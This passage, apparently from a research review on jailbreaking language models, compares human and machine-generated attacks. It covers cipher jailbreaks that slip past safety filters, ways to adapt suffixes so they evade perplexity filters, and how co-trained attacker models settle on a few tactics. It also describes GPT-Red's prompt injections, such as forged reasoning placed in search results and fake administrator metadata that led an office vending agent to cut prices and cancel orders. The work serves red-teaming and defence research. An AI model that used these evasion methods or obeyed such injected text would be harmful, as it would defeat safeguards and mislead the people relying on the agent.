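Jiang and colleagues conclude that attacks from the logs are more adversarial than those from the three automated methods, because they contain more tactics. The averages support this conclusion, but they don't show a consistent difference between humans and machines, because the recruited workers used far fewer tactics than any of the automated methods. The two groups of chatbot users differ by 1.44 tactics per prompt, nearly as much as the combined logs differ from PAIR (1.62). The log prompts had also been selected for succeeding against Tulu2-7B, which probably favoured the more elaborate ones.

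The logs also yielded far more distinct clusters than PAIR did (5,688 against 162), partly because the logs contained 42 times as many prompts.

### Professionals and their ciphers

Professional red-teamers write attacks that look much less natural. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, assembled 28 jailbreaks at Anthropic. According to their catalogue, 15 came from outside submissions to the company's bug bounty, 5 from expert red-teamers at the UK and US AI safety institutes, and 8 from published work. Two of the published ones, a GCG suffix and a prefix found by automated search, are machine-made.

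Of the 28 attacks, 19 use ciphers. They turn letters into runes, emoji, keyboard coordinates or chess openings, or hide the request inside computer code. Ciphers are about as common outside the academic literature, making up 14 of the 20 attacks from bounty hunters and the institutes. Another attack works mainly by splitting the request, but the catalogue also lists encoding as one of its mechanisms.

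The strategies behind these attacks are more familiar than the wording. Only 6 of the 19 ciphers use encoding alone. The other 13 combine it with something else, such as a persona in 5 cases. Once a person invents a scheme, a simple program can apply it to any request, so one idea can produce unlimited prompts.

The defences probably explain why so many of the jailbreaks use ciphers. Many of the 28 were developed against safeguards on biological weapons material, which companies protect with filters that check both the user's messages and the model's replies. A forum user in 2023 mainly had to persuade the model, but a bounty hunter may also have to get past a filter, and a persuasive story won't help with that. Encoding the request helps it get through, and at least 6 of the 19 ciphers also disguise the reply.

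Zhu and colleagues chose the 28 attacks to cover a broad range of realistic techniques, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate of how often professionals use ciphers. The catalogue also does not show how many submissions they passed over, but it does show that skilled people regularly produce cipher attacks.

Competition entrants are another group, with some of the same incentives as bounty hunters. They attack targets chosen by the organisers and aim for whatever result the organisers reward. A log of every entry would include the failed attempts that a published list of winning prompts would leave out.

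### Successes survive and failures disappear

Nearly all these collections favour attacks that worked. People post jailbreaks they are proud of, bounties pay for results, and Jiang and colleagues threw out every prompt that failed on Tulu2-7B. This selection affects both which tactics appear and how effective they look.

Suppose that a share h_i of all human attempts use tactic i, and that an attempt with this tactic passes the collector's filter with probability s_i. The tactic's share of the finished collection is then

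h_i × s_i / Σ_j (h_j × s_j)

Suppose 20% of attempts use ciphers and 80% use personas. The filter is a small model that can rarely decode ciphers, so 5% of the cipher prompts pass, compared with 40% of the persona prompts. Ciphers then make up 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.32), or about 3%, of the collection. Treating the collection as a record of what people send would underestimate the share of ciphers by a factor of more than six.

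These numbers are invented, but the logs carry the same risk. Tulu2-7B is a small model, with seven billion parameters, and a model that can't read a cipher replies harmlessly without refusing. The moderation tool, applied earlier, would tend to miss a conversation in which both sides were encoded. The low share of obfuscation in the chat logs may therefore be due as much to the filters as to what users wrote.

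A developer who measures a defender's failure rate on such a collection gets an average weighted towards attacks that beat some earlier model. That rate could be higher than the defender's true rate against people, because the collection leaves out many weak attempts, or lower, if it leaves out tactics that only a stronger model can understand.

### Whether published attacks go stale

Jailbreak collections also become outdated. The DAN prompts were written for an early ChatGPT, and developers have had years to train against them. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) could not always reproduce the originally published success rates of the attacks they used. They suggest that older models may have been easier to break, but also that studies define success differently and that attacks tuned to one model don't always work on another.

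Their benchmark seems at first to contain clear evidence of staleness. They sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then wrapped in known jailbreaks. Across all eight models, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with the jailbreaks, but it fell for Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6.

The three smallest models became less safe by about 21 percentage points on average. Given the overall rise of 7.57 points, the average change for the five larger models must have been close to zero. One explanation is that their developers trained them to recognise well-known jailbreaks and refuse anything that looks like one. If so, the attacks have become less effective because they are well known, and using one to disguise a harmful request now makes the request easier to detect.

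Maple and colleagues list two other explanations and say their results can't distinguish between them. A model may have failed to decode or follow the disguised request and given a harmless reply by accident. Or the automated judge may have failed to understand a disguised reply and marked it as safe.

The judge's errors are a serious problem. On a set of replies with human labels, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those rates it would flag at least 37.9% of replies from any model, but it flagged only 18.65% overall under attack, so its accuracy must vary a good deal between kinds of reply. If its accuracy also varies between plain and attacked requests, the results could show a fall in unsafe replies that didn't happen. Chance may also contribute, because each model's baseline rests on 264 replies, which gives a standard error of about 1.8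 points if the true rate is 10%.

The choice of settings also complicates the comparison between small and large models. Maple and colleagues tried several versions of each attack on Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept those that succeeded most. Qwen2.5-7B is also one of the three small models in the benchmark, so the attacks were partly fitted to it. Newer models may resist these versions and still be vulnerable to the underlying tactic. A direct test of whether attacks become less effective on newer models would run the same attacks on successive generations of a model, with the same judge throughout.

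Readers also can't tell which of the attacks people wrote. The benchmark draws on academic papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and Maple and colleagues keep the attacks' identities secret so that developers can't train against them. At least one attack was partly machine-made, since it used Qwen2.5-7B to generate its prompts.

The results by category suggest that some old human tactics still work. Role-play and template attacks, the category closest to the forum jailbreaks of 2023, drew unsafe replies 35.7% of the time on average across the eight models, the highest rate of any category. Attacks that put the request in a structured format came next, at 32.8%. Encoding tricks were among the weakest, at under 15%, although ciphers dominate Zhu and colleagues' catalogue. The two results are compatible because the benchmark's open-weight models include small ones that may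 not be able to decode a cipher, while the bounty hunters attacked a capable model behind a filter.

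## Keeping machine-written attacks fluent and natural

An automated attacker writes readable text only if its design leads it to. GCG keeps any change to its suffix that makes the model more likely to agree, whether or not the result reads naturally. With a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes. If 100 tokens would read naturally at each position, about 10⁴⁰ of those suffixes are readable, or one in 10⁵⁰. A readable suffix might work as well as the best gibberish, but a search that ignores readability is very unlikely to find one.

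### Perplexity

Researchers usually measure fluency with perplexity. A language model gives each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

This is the same as multiplying the n probabilities together, taking the reciprocal, and taking the nth root. If a four-token text has probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02, the product is 0.00025, the reciprocal is 4,000, and the fourth root is about 7.95. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. One unlikely token can change the result a lot. If the last probability were 0.00002 instead of 0.02, the perplexity would be about 45.

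In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to compare the perplexity of several attacks. Their own attack uses an uncensored model to rewrite each of 520 harmful requests in seven ways, one for each of Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion, such as scarcity and authority. The table shows each attack's perplexity and its average ASR across the six models they tested.

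| Attack | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Mean ASR, share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 15,895.51 | 15.8% |
| Plain request plus a short agreeing phrase | 52.50 | 12.9% |
| PAIR | 45.10 | 70.0% |
| PAP, using logical appeals | 26.67 | 48.3% |
| Seven persuasive rewrites | 23.62 | 45.2% |

Guessing uniformly over GPT-2's 50,257-token vocabulary would give a perplexity of 50,257, so GPT-2 predicted the GCG prompts only slightly better than chance. The PAIR prompts had a perplexity about 350 times lower. Their perplexity was even lower than that of the plain requests with an agreeing phrase, perhaps because those requests are short and give the model little context.

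In this comparison the fluent attacks were also stronger, and PAIR beat GCG on all six models. But the attacks did not have equal chances, because PAIR revises its prompt after a failure and the persuasive attack counts as successful if any of its seven rewrites works. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues also ran GCG from a benchmark's ready-made implementation. When Paulus and colleagues gave GCG full access to the target model, it broke Qwen2.5-7B on 61.6% of requests, against 45.0% for PAIR. On Llama-3.1-8B the two were nearly equal, at 42.8% and 42.5%. GCG's gibberish can therefore be very effective if nothing filters it out.

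### Filters on the defender's side

A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. A threshold of 1,000, for example, would stop a typical GCG prompt but let through all the other attacks in the table.

A filter that averages perplexity over a whole prompt can miss a short stretch of unusual text. For example, if an attacker adds a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 15,000 to 180 tokens of ordinary text with a perplexity of 20, averaging the logarithms gives the whole prompt a perplexity of about 39, lower than the PAIR prompts in the table. A filter can catch such suffixes by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately and blocking the prompt if any stretch has too high a perplexity.

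Scoring shorter stretches of text creates more false alarms, because ordinary prompts contain product codes, misspellings, program snippets and foreign names. The developer has to set the threshold high enough for these to pass, which also lets some strange attacks through. The results also depend on the scoring model, since models trained on different data can assign different probabilities to the same text.

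### The N-gram threat model

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) built a filter that doesn't depend on any particular language model and used it to compare attacks under the same rules. Their threat model, which describes what an attacker can do, requires attacks to be text that could plausibly occur in ordinary writing. The comparison also accounts for how much computation each attack uses.

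They score the text with an N-gram model, which is a table of how often short sequences of tokens occur in a large collection of text, here one trillion tokens. They use bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens. The basic estimate of a token's probability is

p(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs)

A model built from pair counts has to give a small probability to pairs that never occur in the collection, or a single new pair would make the perplexity infinite. Because the score comes from counts, anyone can look up which pairs made a prompt unusual and where else they occur, which isn't possible with a neural model's perplexity.

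The filter examines the prompt in windows of eight tokens, with a perplexity threshold of 38,276. This is less lenient than it sounds, because bigrams predict text poorly and eight tokens is a short stretch, so even normal writing can score high. Suppose a window contains six token pairs with a probability of one in a thousand and two with a probability of one in a billion. Its perplexity is about 31,600, so it passes. If a third pair is also one in a billion, the perplexity rises to about 178,000 and the prompt fails. An attacker can therefore use some very strange pairs, but has to space them out.

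Boreiko and colleagues measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual arithmetic steps. Counting queries would hide large differences between attacks. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads. A GCG run that tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, on a seven-billion-parameter model with 100-token prompts, would use about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. A PAIR run that makes 20 attempts, with models of the same size processing 3,000 tokens per attempt, would use about 8.4 × 10¹⁴, roughly 400 times fewer.

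The filter almost completely stops GCG in its original form, cutting its average ASR to about 1% (the paper reports 9%, which does not match its figures for individual models). This result alone would suggest that attacks written by language models are the main threat, because they are fluent without special effort.

Boreiko and colleagues then adapted the attacks to the filter, which changed their ranking. Attacks that search directly over tokens did significantly better than recent attacks written by a language model. An adapted version of PRS, which combines a hand-written template with a random search for a suffix, averaged an 82% attack success rate. The successful attacks relied on rare bigrams, including some typical of Reddit or computer code and some that never occur in real text.

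An earlier workshop version, *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, reported that even thoroughly adapted attacks struggled to exceed 40% ASR against safety-tuned models, and concluded that models were less prone to attack in realistic chats than people had believed. The later result for PRS is twice as high. ASR against a filter therefore partly reflects how much work went into adapting the attack. The apparent drop in ASR from a fluency constraint can shrink a great deal once attackers have had time to work around it.

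An attack can pass this filter and still be unreadable word salad, like one adapted suffix that Boreiko and colleagues print. The bigram model checks only whether neighbouring tokens go together, so every pair in a sentence can be plausible while the whole sentence means nothing. The filter also wrongly rejects some text that isn't in English.

### Building fluency into the search

Attackers can also aim for fluency directly instead of discarding texts that fail a filter. One way is to add a fluency term to the quantity that the search tries to minimise:

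L(x) + λ × ln PPL(x)

L(x) is low when the prompt x makes the defender likely to comply, and λ sets how much weight fluency gets. Suppose a gibberish suffix has L = 1 and a perplexity of 15,000, while a readable one has L = 2 and a perplexity of 40. Their log perplexities differ by about 5.9, so the search selects the readable suffix if λ is above roughly 0.17, even though its higher L means the defender is less likely to comply.

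Another method restricts the search to likely tokens. BEAST, one of the attacks in Boreiko and colleagues' comparison, builds its suffix from left to right. At each position it takes candidate tokens from a language model's predictions, keeps the few partial suffixes that bring the defender closest to complying, and extends those. It excludes very unlikely tokens, so it cannot reach most of the suffixes available to GCG. But the suffix can still ramble, because each token only has to be a plausible continuation of what came before.

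AutoDAN starts from readable text and recombines it. According to Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues, its prompts are readable but take a lot of computation to produce. They contrast it with AdvPrompter, which, once trained, produces suffixes within seconds, while earlier methods could take hours for a single prompt. These attacks differ from GCG in much more than fluency, so a difference in ASR between them and GCG doesn't isolate the effect of fluency. Measuring that effect would require running the same search with and without a fluency constraint, on the same budget.

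### The KL penalty

An attacker model starts out fluent because it has learned to predict ordinary text, but reinforcement learning could gradually destroy this if gibberish earned more reward. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In Self-RedTeam, the penalty is part of the formula that determines how strongly training reinforces the token at position t:

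Aₜ = R − β × Σᵢ₌ₜ…ᴛ ln [π_θ(yᵢ | y₍<ᵢ₎) / π_ref(yᵢ | y₍<ᵢ₎)]

R is the reward for the whole output, π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The sum runs from the current token to the last one. T. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.01. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the frozen copy gives it 0.001, the logarithm of the ratio is about 6.2, so that token lowers the reward by about 0.06. A token with the same probability under both models does not change the reward, even if it is rare.

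AdvGame, the two-model system by Paulus and colleagues, has the same kind of penalty with a coefficient of 0.1. The two systems' rewards are on different scales, so the penalty isn't necessarily ten times stronger. Paulus and colleagues argue that the penalty keeps both models close to their starting versions and therefore within human-readable text, and that this makes the search easier because readable text is a small part of all possible text.

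The mathematics supports them on gibberish. Against a fixed defender, the best attacker under such a penalty sends each prompt x with probability

ρ*(x) ∝ ρ_ref(x) × exp(R(x)/β)

Here ρ_ref(x) is the probability that the starting model writes x. With β = 0.1, an attack whose reward is 1 higher than its alternatives' becomes e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as common relative to them. If each token in a 20-token suffix had a one-in-a-million chance, the starting model would write the suffix with probability 10⁻¹²⁰, and multiplying that by 22,000 makes no practical difference.

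A fluent but unusual tactic can still become common. If the starting model would use it in one prompt out of 10,000, and it is the only tactic that earns the extra reward, the same calculation raises its share to about 69% of all attacks. A penalty strong enough to exclude gibberish therefore keeps the wording natural but can allow a complete change in the mix of tactics, so it does little to keep the attacks' strategies similar to those of human jailbreaks.

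Paulus and colleagues' only evidence that the attacks are readable is this argument about the objective. Their main text gives no perplexities or human ratings for the attacks, and none of their ablations, which change one part of the system at a time, removes the penalty. It is therefore unknown how much the penalty weakens the attacks, if at all, but the trained attacker was still fairly strong. With ten tries per request, it broke the original Qwen2.5-7B on 55.6% of requests, more than PAIR or TAP but less than GCG. On Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on 34.4%, less than all three.

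Restricting the attacker to readable text also affects the defender. The table shows each attack's success rate (ASR) against Qwen2.5-7B before and after AdvGame training, measured as the share of HarmBench requests on which the attack succeeded.

| Attack | Original model | After AdvGame training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 84% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% | 80% |
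| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 59% |

Training on readable attacks protected considerably against unreadable ones, but less than against other readable ones. The same was true of Llama-3.1-8B, with reductions of 79%, 74% and 43%. Paulus and colleagues accept this limitation and propose leaving unreadable attacks to perplexity-based classifiers. Boreiko and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since PRS succeeded 82% of the time on average after they adapted it to a filter. A neural classifier would probably catch more unreadable attacks than a bigram model does, but it would also need testing against attacks adapted to it.

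Self-RedTeam's revision faithfulness reward also favours plain language, though its purpose is to keep the attacker on topic. Under a similar rule in AdvGame, a rewrite that the judge considers unfaithful to the original can never beat a faithful one. These rules would discourage the attacker from inventing a cipher that its judge couldn't read, even if the defender could decode the message and comply.

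The KL penalty alone might not discourage ciphers, because it compares probabilities given the attacker's full context, including the original request. Once a capable model has begun to encode a known sentence, each encoded token can be quite predictable and so incur little penalty. A perplexity filter scores only the finished prompt, in which the same tokens look random.

### Fluent text and human text

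Low perplexity means that a text is typical for the model that scores it. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues describe their persuasive prompts as more human-readable because of their low perplexity, which is a reasonable claim about readability. But the text with the lowest score in their table was written by one language model and scored by another. They didn't score any human jailbreaks for comparison, so the result can't show that people write like this.

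What people type is often less predictable than tidy prose. For example, a 20-token sentence might have a perplexity of 20. If a typo splits one word into three tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity rises to about 34. Slang and missing punctuation can have similar effects, and the ciphers that expert red-teamers use would raise perplexity far more. If a developer rewarded an attacker for minimizing perplexity, the attacks would end up tidier than most human writing.

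Some human jailbreaks probably have very low perplexity for reasons unrelated to style. Popular DAN prompts appear on many web pages, and a model trained on many copies may predict them almost word for word. GPT-2 predates ChatGPT, so its training data can't include them. A newer model could therefore assign a famous human jailbreak a lower perplexity than GPT-2 does.

Self-RedTeam's results show how hard it is to interpret a change in perplexity. Liu and colleagues scored attacks with the starting model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusals removed. Attacks from self-play had a perplexity of 20.00, which rose to 24.74 when training also included examples of helpful replies to benign requests. They interpret the near-tripling from the comparison figure of 8.62 to 24.74 as evidence that the attacker had discovered novel strategies.

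The paper's main text attributes the 8.62 to an attacker trained against a fixed defender, but its appendix table attributes it to the starting model before training. The table is probably right, because it labels that row as the base model and calculates the other differences from it. If so, the increase shows that training changed the attacks, but not that co-training changed them more than training against a fixed defender would have.

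Some increase is also to be expected from almost any training. When the scoring model sees the same context as the attacker, the logarithm of the perplexity splits into two parts:

ln PPL_ref = H(π_θ) + KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

H, the trained attacker's entropy, measures how varied its writing is, and KL is its average drift per token from the starting model. Before training, the drift is zero. Going from 8.62 to 24.74 adds about 1.05 to the logarithm. That increase could come from more varied writing, from drift, or from both. New strategies would cause drift, but so would awkward phrasing, rarer topics, or the same strategy presented in a different style.

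Liu and colleagues' diversity measure does little to separate these. It rose from 0.8320 for the starting model to 0.8661 for self-play, but was slightly lower, at 0.8628, for the version with the highest perplexity, so attacks with higher perplexity were not always more diverse. The tactic labels they obtained from GPT-4o are a more direct test of whether the attacker's strategies changed.

We can't tell from these numbers whether the attacks became more or less like human jailbreaks. Moving from an average perplexity of 8.62 to 24.74 would bring them closer if human jailbreaks averaged 40 under the same model, but further away if they averaged 10. Even matching averages would be weak evidence, because a mix of extremely predictable prompts and gibberish could have the same average as a human corpus. The distribution of scores would also have to match, and prompts with the same score can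 still differ in other ways.

Human judgements would be a more direct test of naturalness. Researchers could mix human and machine jailbreaks that make the same requests and ask readers to tell them apart. If readers see equal numbers of each kind and are right with probability a, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 2a − 1, so an accuracy of 70% would imply a distance of at least 0.40. An accuracy of 50% would show only that these readers couldn't tell the difference, since a classifier might still detect patterns they missed.

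Asking readers to rate how natural each prompt sounds would be easier, but it would answer a narrower question. Readers would probably rate a polished machine-written story highly and a person's emoji cipher poorly. These ratings would help a developer who wants attacks that pass as normal messages. To learn whether the attacks resemble what people send, researchers need to compare them with human jailbreaks, including strange-looking ones.

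## Which strategies co-trained attackers find

Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to label attackers' tactics, because perplexity can't show whether those tactics have changed. They took about 250 attacks from each of two attackers near the end of training, one trained in self-play against a defender that kept adapting and the other against a fixed defender. Both attackers rewrote the same seeds, some harmful and some benign. GPT-4o compared each seed with its rewrite and chose the dominant tactic from the 35 that Jiang and colleagues had defined by hand while reading chat logs.

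| Dominant tactic | Fixed defender | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the request in a detailed context | 86.3% | 27.6% |
| Downplaying the request with subtler wording | under "other" | 29.8% |
| Implying the harm | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| Giving the request a moral purpose | under "other" | 10.7% |
| Coded language or pseudonyms | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Other tactics | 6.1% | 0.8% |

Liu and colleagues measured how evenly each attacker spread its attacks across tactics using the Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of attacks that use tactic i. For self-play, the five named tactics contribute 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.26, from the most common to the least, and the few remaining attacks bring the total to 2.20. Raising 2 to that power gives an effective count of 4.6, meaning the mix is as varied as 4.6 tactics used equally often. The attacker with a fixed defender had an entropy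 of 0.90 and an effective count of 1.9.

The two mixes also differ widely. The shares for detailed context alone differ by 58.7 percentage points, so the total variation distance is at least 0.587. Any comparison between machine and human attacks therefore depends heavily on how the machine attacker was trained.

### The missing personas

The five named tactics account for 99.2% of the self-play attacks, and none is a persona, so at most about two attacks in the sample could have had a persona as their dominant tactic. GPT-4o could have chosen one, because the list of 35 includes playing an evil chatbot. People use personas much more often. Playing a character was the most common label among the forum jailbreaks that Hawkins and colleagues classified.

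Personas still worked against the models that Liu and colleagues started from. Before training, the DAN prompts drew harmful replies from the four ordinary models 22% to 54% of the time. A likelier explanation is that the attacker seldom tried them. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already writes occasionally, and the attacker's instructions describe jailbreaking as turning a simple harmful prompt into a more complicated one. Adding context fits that description better than inventing a character. Any personas the attacker did try may also have been too crude to earn a reward, whereas forum users had refined theirs.

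The table gives each attack only one label, so a persona inside a detailed story might count only as context. The shares are therefore not comparable with Jiang and colleagues' counts, for which GPT-4 listed every tactic in the chat-log prompts and found more than six per prompt on average. Liu and colleagues did not run a human corpus through the same procedure, and they don't report checking GPT-4o's labels against human ones, so we don't know how far the self-play mix is from a human mix.

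The benign seeds also make the tactic shares harder to interpret. GPT-4o could reasonably label a harmless prompt made to look like a jailbreak as implied harm, although a malicious person wouldn't send it as an attack. Liu and colleagues don't give separate tactic shares for harmful seeds.

They do give the entropy for benign seeds, which was 2.29 for self-play and 1.71 for the attacker with a fixed defender. This allows a rough calculation for the harmful ones. The entropy of a mixture is never lower than the weighted average of its parts' entropies. If half the sampled seeds were benign, as in training, and these figures come from the same sample, then for the attacker with a fixed defender

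0.90 ≥ (1.71 + H_harmful) / 2

so H_harmful is at most 0.09, an effective count of less than 1.1. On harmful seeds, this attacker would have used a single tactic almost every time. The same calculation for self-play gives an entropy of at most 2.11 and an effective count of at most 4.3, so its variety probably wasn't confined to benign seeds, though the calculation gives no lower limit.

The examples Liu and colleagues print suggest that some of these tactics are also clumsy. In one, the attacker turns a general request about exploiting vulnerable people into a request for a particular fraud, with a target group and a cover story. These details hardly disguise the request. Another attacker turns a plain history question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge into one about a "cryptic prophecy". A person could write either prompt, but neither looks much like a practised human jailbreak.

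### Why an attacker settles on a few tactics

Rewarding an attacker only for success gives it no incentive to keep using its second-best tactic, so even a small advantage can make one tactic dominate if the advantage lasts. Suppose two tactics start with equal shares and succeed 60% and 50% of the time. Each update multiplies the weight of tactic i by exp(ηsᵢ), where sᵢ is its success rate and η sets the size of the update. If η is 1, the better tactic makes up about 90% of attacks after 22 updates and about 99% after 44.

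A defender that adapts can remove the advantage. If it learns to refuse the leading tactic and that tactic's success rate falls to 40%, the attacker starts to shift towards the other one. This is the usual argument for co-training, and it fits the more even mix of tactics in self-play. The result also depends on the defender's weaknesses, because the attacker is rewarded for whatever works against that defender at that moment. People may prefer different tactics because they learned them against other models or from one another.

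Liu and colleagues found that the attacker with a fixed defender also narrowed its subject matter. It kept returning to themes such as disinformation campaigns, even when the seeds were about something else. The share of rewrites that kept the seed's harmful or benign label fell to about 60%, even though the attacker was rewarded for keeping it. Once an attacker has found a topic on which the defender fails, it can get more reward by drifting towards that topic than by staying faithful to the seed.

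In self-play, the reward for keeping the label discourages this drift. It also discourages ciphers that the judge can't read, which may help explain why context and softer wording are so common in the self-play mix. The attacker's private reasoning before each attack also seems to make attacks more varied, since self-play without it produced the least diverse attacks.

More recently, Tava (2026) tracked tactics throughout training in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. The experiment co-trained a Qwen2.5-14B attacker with a much smaller defender, Phi-4-mini, in three runs. Apart from a small KL penalty, the attacker's reward depended only on success, and its instructions didn't describe any tactics. An automated labeller used sentence embeddings to match each successful attack to the closest of seven short descriptions of tactics.

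| Tactic family | Untrained attacker | First three updates | Last three updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical or fictional framing | 0.0% | 14.4% | 63.2% |
| Asking for the content in another format | 65.0% | 53.2% | 15.7% |
| Building a benign-looking scenario | 0.0% | 10.4% | 11.1% |
| Overriding earlier instructions | 30.0% | 16.8% | 7.7% |
| Giving the model a persona | 0.0% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
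| Disguising the request | 5.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Claiming authority | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The move towards fictional framing is clear, even though the untrained column is based on only 20 successes, compared with 5,616 in the last column. This attacker ended up relying mainly on fictional framing, which was also the largest class among the most common tactics in the chat logs. Personas stayed rare, as in Self-RedTeam. An attacker can therefore come to rely on a common human tactic while its overall mix of tactics becomes less like that of people.

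The result also varied between runs that differed only in random seed. Fictional framing made up 79%, 63% and 32% of successes at the last update. In the run with 32%, the attacker also often used benign-looking scenarios, format changes and instruction overrides. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about which tactics co-training favours.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), a follow-up that also reanalysed these runs, compared a co-trained attacker with one that faced a frozen defender. Attacks became less varied sooner against the frozen defender, but after 24 updates both attackers had lost about half the original variety in their attacks on each request. By then, fictional framing made up roughly 60% of the co-trained attacker's test attacks, up from 5% before training. The other attacker alternated between fictional framing and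 format changes.

This seems to conflict with Self-RedTeam, in which co-training kept the mix of attack strategies fairly even. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues' defender learned to resist its partner's attacks better than Tava's did. By the end of training, Liu and colleagues' defender gave almost no harmful replies to those attacks. Tava's defender received only about 12 optimisation steps per update, and 57% to 65% of the attacker's training attacks still succeeded in the last four rounds of attacker training. If the attacker's main tactic keeps working, training puts little pressure on the attacker to change it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, the two systems also differ in their rewards, instructions and models, and Tava ran each condition only once.

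Tava's records also show that counting tactics can miss a loss of variety. In one run, the attacker's mix of families became more even, but the attacks within each family became more alike. The sum of the squared family shares fell from 0.400 to 0.277, equivalent to going from 2.5 to 3.6 equally common families, while the average embedding distance between attacks with the same family and request fell from 0.208 to 0.130. Similarly, a human corpus could contain many ways of using a fictional frame where the machine repeats one or two, and tactic counts would not show the difference.

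### When the attacker refuses to attack

Sharing one model between attacker and defender can also limit what the attacker will write. Liu and colleagues had this problem with Llama. They sampled thousands of rewrites from the second half of training and used another model to identify refusals.

| Starting model | Attacks refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,144 of 4,527 | 25.27% |
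| Llama-3.1-8B with refusals removed | 339 of 4,705 | 7.21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3,121 | 0.10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 of 4,691 | 0.04% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5 of 4,698 | 0.11% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's existing tendency to refuse too much, which can carry over into the attacker role because both roles share the same weights. The version with refusals removed had a much lower rate, which supports this explanation. Its remaining refusals may have come from self-play, which trains the same weights to refuse harmful requests.

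When the attacker refuses to rewrite a request, the defender gets a harmless message to answer and little practice against jailbreaks. If the attacker refuses the most serious requests most often, the defender will also see fewer attacks on those subjects and more on milder ones. Liu and colleagues don't break the refusals down by subject, so it isn't clear whether this happened. One checkpoint even refused to rewrite a harmless seed, the question about the Khmer Rouge.

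The defenders based on Llama still became safer on most tests. An attacker can therefore be useful without covering everything, but these results don't show which human attacks it left out. Developers can avoid some of the problem by starting with an attacker that has no safety training. Wallace and colleagues did this in their smaller controlled experiments at OpenAI, though they built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5.

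### How GPT-Red searches for attacks

GPT-Red has much more freedom to experiment than the Self-RedTeam attacker, which writes one prompt per round. It can run programs and save draft attacks as files. It can also test drafts on the defender with a tool that returns the defender's behaviour, feedback from judges and sometimes the probabilities of the defender's tokens. GPT-Red can keep revising and retesting an attack until it submits a final version.

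In a typical round, the training system chooses a task, a defender, a place where GPT-Red may insert text, and a harmful goal, such as stealing simulated private data or deleting a directory. After GPT-Red submits its attack, the system discards the practice attempts, checks that the attack follows the rules, and inserts it into the defender's task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and for completing the original task. Both models then learn from the result.

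The rules are meant to exclude attacks that a real adversary couldn't make. In prompt-injection tasks, GPT-Red may normally change one tool result or a limited set of files, such as one web page or an email. It can't edit the user's privileged instructions or change how the search tool works. Some tasks also limit the attack's length or require a certain format. Programs and language models check whether each attack follows these rules, and an invalid attack receives no reward.

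An attack can be valid under these rules without being likely. Few outsiders could test hundreds of drafts against a copy of the target or see its token probabilities. But once GPT-Red finds an attack, anyone who controls the web page or email could use it.

For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues add two more filters. The first rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for something like a translation, since the answer would give the user little new. The second rejects attacks that don't resemble plausible user conversations. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame have no comparable requirement. Depending on how strict it is, the second filter could exclude some odd machine-generated attacks, but also the strange ciphers that human experts send. It doesn't compare the attacker's mix of tactics with a human one, so an attacker could pass it every time with the same plausible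 story.

### What GPT-Red found

Early in training, GPT-Red mostly told the defender to ignore its previous instructions, one of the oldest human tactics. Later it learned to imitate the defender's private reasoning in text placed in a search result. This text discussed an invented policy and included a decision to carry out the harmful action, so the defender could continue as if it had already made that decision.

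Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red found this tactic independently and that it was new at the time, though other researchers found it at about the same time. It shows that a machine tactic can look unfamiliar only because people haven't discovered it yet. Most ordinary users probably wouldn't find it by chance, because it depends on knowing how a reasoning model writes out its reasoning.

Other attacks are closer to ordinary deception. GPT-Red attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office after practising in a simulation. It added false metadata that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator, which got the agent to cut prices, order an expensive item and cancel another customer's order. In another case, it produced a realistic image of a coffee-shop receipt that contained a malicious web address. A human fraudster might well think of impersonating an administrator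 or forging a receipt.

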